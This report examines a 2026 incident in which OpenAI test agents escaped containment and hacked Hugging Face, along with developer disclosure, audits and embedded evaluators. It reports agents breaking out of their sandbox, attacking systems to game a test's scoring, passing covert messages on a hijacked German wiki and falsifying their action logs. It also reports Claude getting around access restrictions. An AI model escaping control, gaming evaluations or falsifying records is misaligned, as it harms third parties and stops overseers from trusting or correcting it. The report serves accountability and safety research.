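In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

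The dates below for OpenAI's internal events come from its blog post of 26 August 2026, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, and from the technical report it published the same day.

| Date in 2026 | Inside OpenAI | Public statements about the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unapproved message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have | None |
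| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert; staff traced it to a hacking test but advised that the test did not have to stop | None |
| 5–7 July | Staff found that agents had taken over an internal system, shut it down, added protections and resumed testing | None |
| 11–13 July | Nobody noticed the break-in at Hugging Face | None |
| 16–17 July | Staff asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data | Hugging Face announced the breach |
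| 19–20 July | An alert led staff to the agents' activity; they connected it to the breach and told Hugging Face | None |
| 21 July | | OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible |
| 5 August | | OpenAI staff described the earlier events at a security conference |
| 26 August | | OpenAI and outside investigators published full reports |

OpenAI's staff acted quickly once they understood what had happened. They told Hugging Face within about a day of the 19 July alert, and the company told the public the day after that. But about eight weeks had passed since a team first saw agents reach the internet without permission.

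OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the problem on 5 July did not know about the message board or its significance, although staff who responded to the alert on 27 June had already identified it. OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. It estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In its blog post, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while its technical report, published the same day, says only that they "could have".

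Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which described an autonomous AI agent running on an unknown model and said that the company had informed law enforcement. The disclosure probably helped OpenAI identify the agents as its own, because OpenAI's staff already knew about the breach when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face then confirmed that OpenAI's systems appeared in Hugging Face's own investigation.

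For two weeks after its admission, OpenAI disclosed much less than Hugging Face, the company its agents had attacked. In late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report, while OpenAI offered seven bullet points, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). At the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, OpenAI's staff spoke publicly for the first time about the origins of the breach in May, Fortune (2026) reported.

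In July, KQED found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed failures to contain their models, and warned that the other developers' silence did not mean they had had no such failures. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that by late August, Anthropic and Meta had said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests.

### Limits on the outside investigation

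OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data.

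The investigation had these limits:

- OpenAI set the period under study as 26 June to 13 July. This left out the first signs in May and most of the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems.
- The researchers agreed not to examine how well the safeguards had worked, how OpenAI had investigated or what it planned to fix.
- They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also put out of reach of its own researchers. They had to ask OpenAI for any data they needed.
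- OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. It allowed 30 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, whereas their private report to the company had more than 100.

METR disclosed these terms. It wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report indicated otherwise. METR accepted no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

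METR's researchers had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Some of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and METR could not rule out that the model's analysis was deliberately misleading. METR also worried that a critical report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledged that this worry had affected its judgement during drafting and editing, but stood by its conclusions.

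OpenAI's blog post emphasised that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but METR's investigation found that the agents could already produce the answers. They had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring system.

METR reported little about who at OpenAI knew what in May and June, or why nobody stopped the tests. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers. The public still depends mostly on OpenAI's own account for answers to these questions.

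### What remained unpublished

Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's 37-page report does not include the instructions its researchers gave the agents. Without them, outsiders cannot easily tell how far the instructions encouraged the agents to persist. OpenAI also removed from METR's report some details of how it had trained and used the main model, and it was still reviewing how its staff respond to such incidents. A full technical account could help attackers, so some secrecy is reasonable, but this reason does not obviously apply to the instructions.

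Mission Local reported that California's attorney general opened an investigation and that members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI with little success. A group of state attorneys general also demanded more transparency. Their statement, as summarised in the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, described the experimental model as released, although OpenAI had only used it internally.

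The record of the Hugging Face incident shows late detection and partial disclosure, but does not prove concealment. Nothing published so far shows that anyone at OpenAI knew before 20 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. However, a team knew in late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission, and OpenAI did not disclose this publicly until August. The team may not have realised how serious the signs were.

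A separate incident comes closer to concealment. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another, leaving about 18,000 posts over two months. Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Reuters, 4 September) that OpenAI officials had known about this for weeks but kept it quiet. If so, they probably knew when OpenAI published its long account of the Hugging Face incident, nine days before the Reuters report. Nolan (2026) noted in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters had reported it.

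Whether OpenAI concealed the incident depends partly on what it told regulators. It filed a report with the European Commission, but a spokesperson would not tell reporters when. If OpenAI filed it before Reuters published its story, the company kept the incident from the public but not from the regulator. The wiki's owner and users also had a claim to know.

OpenAI promised clearer rules and published them on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI still decides which events qualify.

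### Whether the law required OpenAI to report the breach

Nobody died or was injured in the Hugging Face breach, so only the last category in California's definition, on deceptive techniques, could apply. The law excludes tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, so KQED oversimplified when it wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena argue that OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking on set tasks and did not anticipate an attack on a real company.

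In July, they also doubted that the agents had deceived OpenAI, since nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's August report made deception more plausible. It found that agents had researched how to alter the records of their actions, and that about 7 percent of the transcripts contained small successful falsifications.

The hardest condition to meet is that the incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and evidence that loss-of-control incidents were now possible, which supports reporting it. But the damage was limited, and Arnold and Llerena thought the link to mass injury was remote. A developer has to decide within weeks whether an incident meets this condition, often before it has the facts that, as Arnold and Llerena point out, incident reports are supposed to supply.

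In Europe, OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to report because the main model was never on the market. This argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available and powered about 5 percent of the agents.

OpenAI may have informed the authorities anyway. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies about the incident.

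### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain what the three had done.

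The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in public posts. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside safety monitors.

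Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an outside investigator, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly when the information is embarrassing. Outsiders cannot judge without knowing what the three shared and what the policies allowed.

The researchers feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals would discourage staff from disagreeing openly about safety. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct. METR's investigation had depended on employees to answer questions and collect data, and employees may be more cautious about what they share with the next investigators.

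## Whether the nuclear record applies to AI developers' safety reports

The nuclear cases suggest that an organisation's interest in avoiding accidents is not enough to make its safety reports reliable. They do not show that most nuclear operators hid problems, or that AI developers are hiding any. This reasoning applies to AI developers to the extent that they too would be harmed by reporting bad findings and can expect nobody else to discover them.

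### What developers have in common with operators

Developers may lose more by reporting problems than electricity companies did. An American utility that shut down a reactor had to buy replacement power, but it usually kept its customers because they had no other supplier. A developer that delays a model to investigate a bad test result may lose customers to a rival. Developers also want to keep secrets from each other. In November 2026 Anthropic removed much of the evidence from an outside assessment of how far AI was speeding up its research. It said it was protecting information that "could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

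Some findings stay inside the company. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, in which the company put its central estimate just below two and said a factor above two seemed plausible. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording may have been accurate, but it left out the company's uncertainty.

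The public version of another part of the August report left out information that mattered more for safety. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the private version described past worrying behaviour by models and how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. These examples convinced the reviewers that the monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested, and that models could sabotage safety research more easily. The reviewers recommended that Anthropic publish four of the items it had removed.

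Developers also choose most of their own tests, as Chubu chose its own simulated earthquakes. Anthropic has acknowledged that designing scenarios to test a model's behaviour involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom", VentureBeat reported. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer promises extra safeguards if a model sabotages its work in more than 5 percent of trials. Engineers write 50 reasonable versions of the test, and the model's sabotage rate averages 10 percent across them, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Two or three versions will probably give a rate below 5 percent, and the developer can publish one of those results without falsifying any figure in its report.

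An AI developer could soften or withhold negative findings, and outsiders would struggle to rule this out. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely reveals whether a company has done so, or the precise conditions of its tests.

Finally, much of the harm from a failure falls on people other than the developer, which gives the developer less reason to pay for preventing it. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems and took over a German wiki whose users had no dealings with OpenAI.

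### Why developers might be more candid

Outsiders can examine a released model much more easily than a reactor. Only TEPCO's staff and contractors normally saw the inside of its reactors, but anyone with an account can question a chatbot and publish the answers. A developer that falsely claimed its public model refused dangerous requests could expect somebody to disprove it quickly. This is the best reason to trust developers' statements about released models more than nuclear operators' statements about cracks in their reactors.

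Developers also keep publishing results that embarrass them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how its model Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House, but did not name the organisations, partly at their request.

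These reports deserve some credit, but TEPCO's staff also reported some of the cracks they found, and were most open about those that would not delay a restart. Anthropic said the actions it described in October had caused minimal harm, and considered them much less severe than the hacking incidents it had reported in July and September. To judge how candid a developer is, outsiders would need to know whether it also reports findings that would force it to delay or withdraw a valuable model.

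AI researchers argue about safety in public far more than the nuclear staff in these cases did. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, openly acknowledged that the company's redactions made METR's work harder to check. But McCandlish was defending the redactions, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may make less senior staff more cautious about speaking publicly.

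Securities law gives listed companies another reason to be careful. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. American companies can face lawsuits and penalties if they mislead investors about something important. But in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that silence breaches the main rule against misleading statements only if it makes something else the company said misleading. The law is also meant to protect investors, and a safety problem can threaten the public without affecting the share price. TEPCO, Chubu and the parent company of Davis-Besse's operator all had listed shares when staff misled regulators.

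### Whether nuclear power is the wrong comparison

Critics reject most lessons from nuclear history because the technologies differ so much. Hatz cites Klyman and Piliero, who object that nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology while AI has uses throughout the economy. Other critics point out that AI is digital and hard to detect, that it develops quickly and unpredictably, and that people disagree about how dangerous it is.

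Hatz replies that the differences between nuclear power and AI are also informative, because it is useful to learn why a policy that worked for nuclear power would fail for AI. Hatz also finds that researchers can use concepts from nuclear history to describe strategic problems, and that this history makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

The reply is sound but sets a low standard, because readers can learn something from almost any comparison if every difference counts as a lesson. Hatz also reviewed only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and their authors were likely to find that history useful. A comparison is more informative when it shows which differences change the result.

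The breadth of AI's uses matters little, because the inference about self-reports concerns people who know of a problem and would lose by admitting it, whatever they make. Competition matters more. INPO worked partly because American electricity companies had few secrets from one another, whereas AI developers compete and would probably be less frank with a similar body. The objections about detection and disagreement also matter, but they make developers' reports harder to trust.

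### What is harder to check in AI

Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them, as some developers have. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. These companies volunteered, so one with something serious to hide could have declined. Even at Anthropic that autumn, METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself.

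AI developers and their reviewers also have no agreed measure of a defect, whereas different inspectors can measure a 13 mm crack and get the same depth, within the error of the instrument. METR and Anthropic had access to much of the same evidence about AI's role in research and still disagreed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

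The numbers were uncertain too. METR's main analysis found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A developer with a threshold of 2 could therefore place itself above or below it without inventing data. Japan's ministry had a similar problem when it asked for reports of flaws without defining how large a flaw had to be, but it could at least set a size later.

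### Third-party audits

Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits by independent experts, who would use non-public information to check developers' claims and judge their practices. The audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally. The proposal has four levels of assurance:

| Level | What auditors could establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice |
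| 2 | Risks across the company, with more internal information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | A wider range of systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | That the company has not deceived them in any important way | Not yet feasible |

An auditor at level 1 would probably have missed the falsification at Hamaoka, because Chubu supplied genuine figures and lied about how it had selected them. A level 2 auditor might have asked for the simulation contractor's original reports, and the NRA's request for them did end the case. But those reports were incomplete, and Chubu's staff had months to prepare.

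Someone auditing an AI developer would need a complete record of the tests it ran, including abandoned ones, stored where the developer could not edit it. This record should be easier to create for AI tests than for old nuclear inspections, because AI tests already run on computers that can log them automatically. It still would not include tests that staff decided not to run.

Another weakness is that auditors may be paid by the company they audit. GE's subsidiary and Hitachi altered inspection records because TEPCO was their client. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to observe waiting periods when they move to or from the AI industry. They also propose a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and call for alternatives to payment by the audited company. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI developers, so they have an interest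 in a larger market for audits, but their proposals would also restrict those organisations.

春夏冬 reports that Anthropic also thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund. Since neither kind of funding exists, Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture directly to evaluate its models and safeguards.

### METR's staff at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR employees, called embedded evaluators, roughly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets outsiders see the information and publish reasoned conclusions.

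Anthropic cannot veto what the METR team publishes, but it can require the team to remove information in categories agreed in advance. Anthropic decides what falls into those categories. METR can say publicly what access it received. Anthropic does not share customer data or legally privileged material, and it normally withholds details of how its models are built.

An assessment that METR published on 5 November gives some idea of how redaction can work in practice. It began in August, before Anthropic announced these arrangements. METR's staff did the work of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic could decline individual requests and remove any non-public information. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

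The British government did something similar after the Windscale fire, when it published a summary and withheld Penney's report. METR had more freedom than Penney, because it wrote its own conclusions and told readers where important evidence was missing. But METR admitted that readers still had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". An earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models had less extensive redactions, and METR (2025) judged them justified on balance when it reviewed the report.

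Close access also has limits. The NRC had inspectors with legal authority stationed at Davis-Besse, but they did not discover that the company had misdescribed its inspections. Expertise helps, and so does being able to repeat a test. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that repeating a test may require the model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

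In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges compares this with accounting, where such ties could disqualify an auditor.

Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the detailed terms, which removed the veto and so addressed part of the criticism. METR has also disagreed with the company. According to 春夏冬, METR concluded in its October review that the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough, not because of safeguards or training, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably detect a high risk. The objection about authority remains unanswered. INPO's reviewers repeatedly told Peach Bottom's owner that the plant was badly run, but it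 kept running until the NRC ordered it to shut down.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice but argues that the terms fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Altman had promised to match Anthropic's plan for evaluators with employee-level access, but OpenAI instead gives each assessor what it needs for an agreed task.

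METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

An investigation with a narrow scope can miss the worst problem. The 2002 investigation of TEPCO started from GE's files, so it did not cover the falsified leak test of the containment at Fukushima Daiichi 1. Similarly, METR could do excellent work on one training run and learn nothing about another.

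OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it would have worked badly at Kori, where the manager who concealed the power failure would have been an obvious person to ask for confirmation. At Peach Bottom, the engineers' account led to a shutdown within a week because the NRC could check it without the company's consent.

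OpenAI can also request delays to publication, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The terms differ most from ordinary nuclear regulation in who controls access:

| Arrangement | Who can remove information | Who can stop or delay publication | Who can end access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October review for Anthropic, on earlier terms | Anthropic, from any part | Anthropic had a veto | METR saw only one internal report |
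| METR's team at Anthropic | Anthropic, within categories that it interprets | Anthropic has no veto | Anthropic takes part voluntarily |
| Apollo's team at OpenAI | OpenAI can request removals | OpenAI can request a delay | The project lasts four months |
| NRC resident inspectors | The NRC decides what is confidential | The NRC | The operator cannot |

### Whistleblower protection

Tips to the authorities exposed both TEPCO's inspection records and Chubu's earthquake data, so whistleblowing worked better in these cases than audits or peer review. It nearly failed at TEPCO, because officials asked the company whether the allegation was true and gave it the informant's name. People inside AI companies need to be able to report to a body that will protect their identity and can demand records directly.

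California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks when they report dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The Act may not protect an employee who gives confidential information to a private evaluator such as METR, because it does not list private evaluators among the recipients. Similar rules would probably not have covered Kei Sugaoka, because he worked for TEPCO's contractor.

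Protection helps only if somebody recognises the problem and objects. Many people at Chubu saw nothing wrong with their method, and the company's internal helpline did not stop the falsification.

### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on advanced AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in other ways:

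- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

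Government evaluators would fix the main weakness of the voluntary arrangements, because a developer could not simply send them away. Approval before release would do less about models that companies use internally, such as the main model in the Hugging Face incident.

Liability would make developers bear more of the harm they cause. In the earlier cost example, however, even an operator that bore the full cost of an accident did better by hiding a defect when exposure was unlikely. Liability therefore works better with inspections that make exposure more likely.

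Legal powers also don't help if a regulator doesn't use them. NISA could have demanded records from TEPCO much sooner. It was part of the industry ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. The Commerce Department similarly exists to promote American business, which is a reason to give a new AI regulator some independence within the department, particularly over what it publishes.

Evaluators also need secure funding. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support them, including how to protect their independence.

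### What a foreign government could rely on

A government with no leading AI developer on its territory may have no evaluators inside such a company and no power to demand its records. Sweden likewise had no inspectors at Chernobyl and no power to demand the plant's records, but in April 1986 radioactive dust from the accident set off alarms at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant. When a model fails a safety test in an American or Chinese data centre, it releases nothing that a foreign instrument could detect.

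Some AI failures leave evidence abroad. OpenAI's agents left posts on the German wiki, and Hugging Face found signs of the attack in its own systems. A government could require companies on its territory to keep good logs and report suspicious activity by AI agents. But experts can trace fallout to its source by tracking the wind and identifying the radioactive material, whereas Hugging Face could not tell whose model had attacked it until OpenAI recognised its own agents. Such logs and reports can also reveal a failure only after a model has done something outside the developer's systems.

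Governments can test released models themselves. They can also make disclosure a condition of selling in their market, as the European Union does to some extent for models already on sale there. A small country has less bargaining power, since a developer could decide not to sell there.

According to Hatz, some researchers favor controlling the supply of advanced chips much as states control nuclear material. Such controls could help a government work out who can train a powerful model, but not what a developer's safety tests found.

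Evaluators' published reports are also useful to foreign governments, but companies remove the details most valuable to competitors, and a foreign state may be a competitor or share information with one. Hatz cites Ding's study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing complex safety technology requires close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. Inspecting a rival country's AI models would raise the same problem.

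A treaty could require governments to warn each other. After Chernobyl, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986), which applies to accidents that may spread significant amounts of radioactive material across a border. An AI treaty would need a different trigger, such as a model escaping its developer's control. Before a government could warn others, it would have to learn of the escape, probably from the developer.

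If a foreign government can obtain any information, it should ask for data rather than conclusions. In Vienna in 1986, Soviet experts left out the fault in the control rods, but the data they handed over on the core helped Western analysts find it. For an AI model, the equivalent would be complete test logs and enough access to repeat the tests. But the Soviet government released its data only after fallout had forced it to explain the accident, and a foreign government that has not heard of an AI failure would not know to ask.
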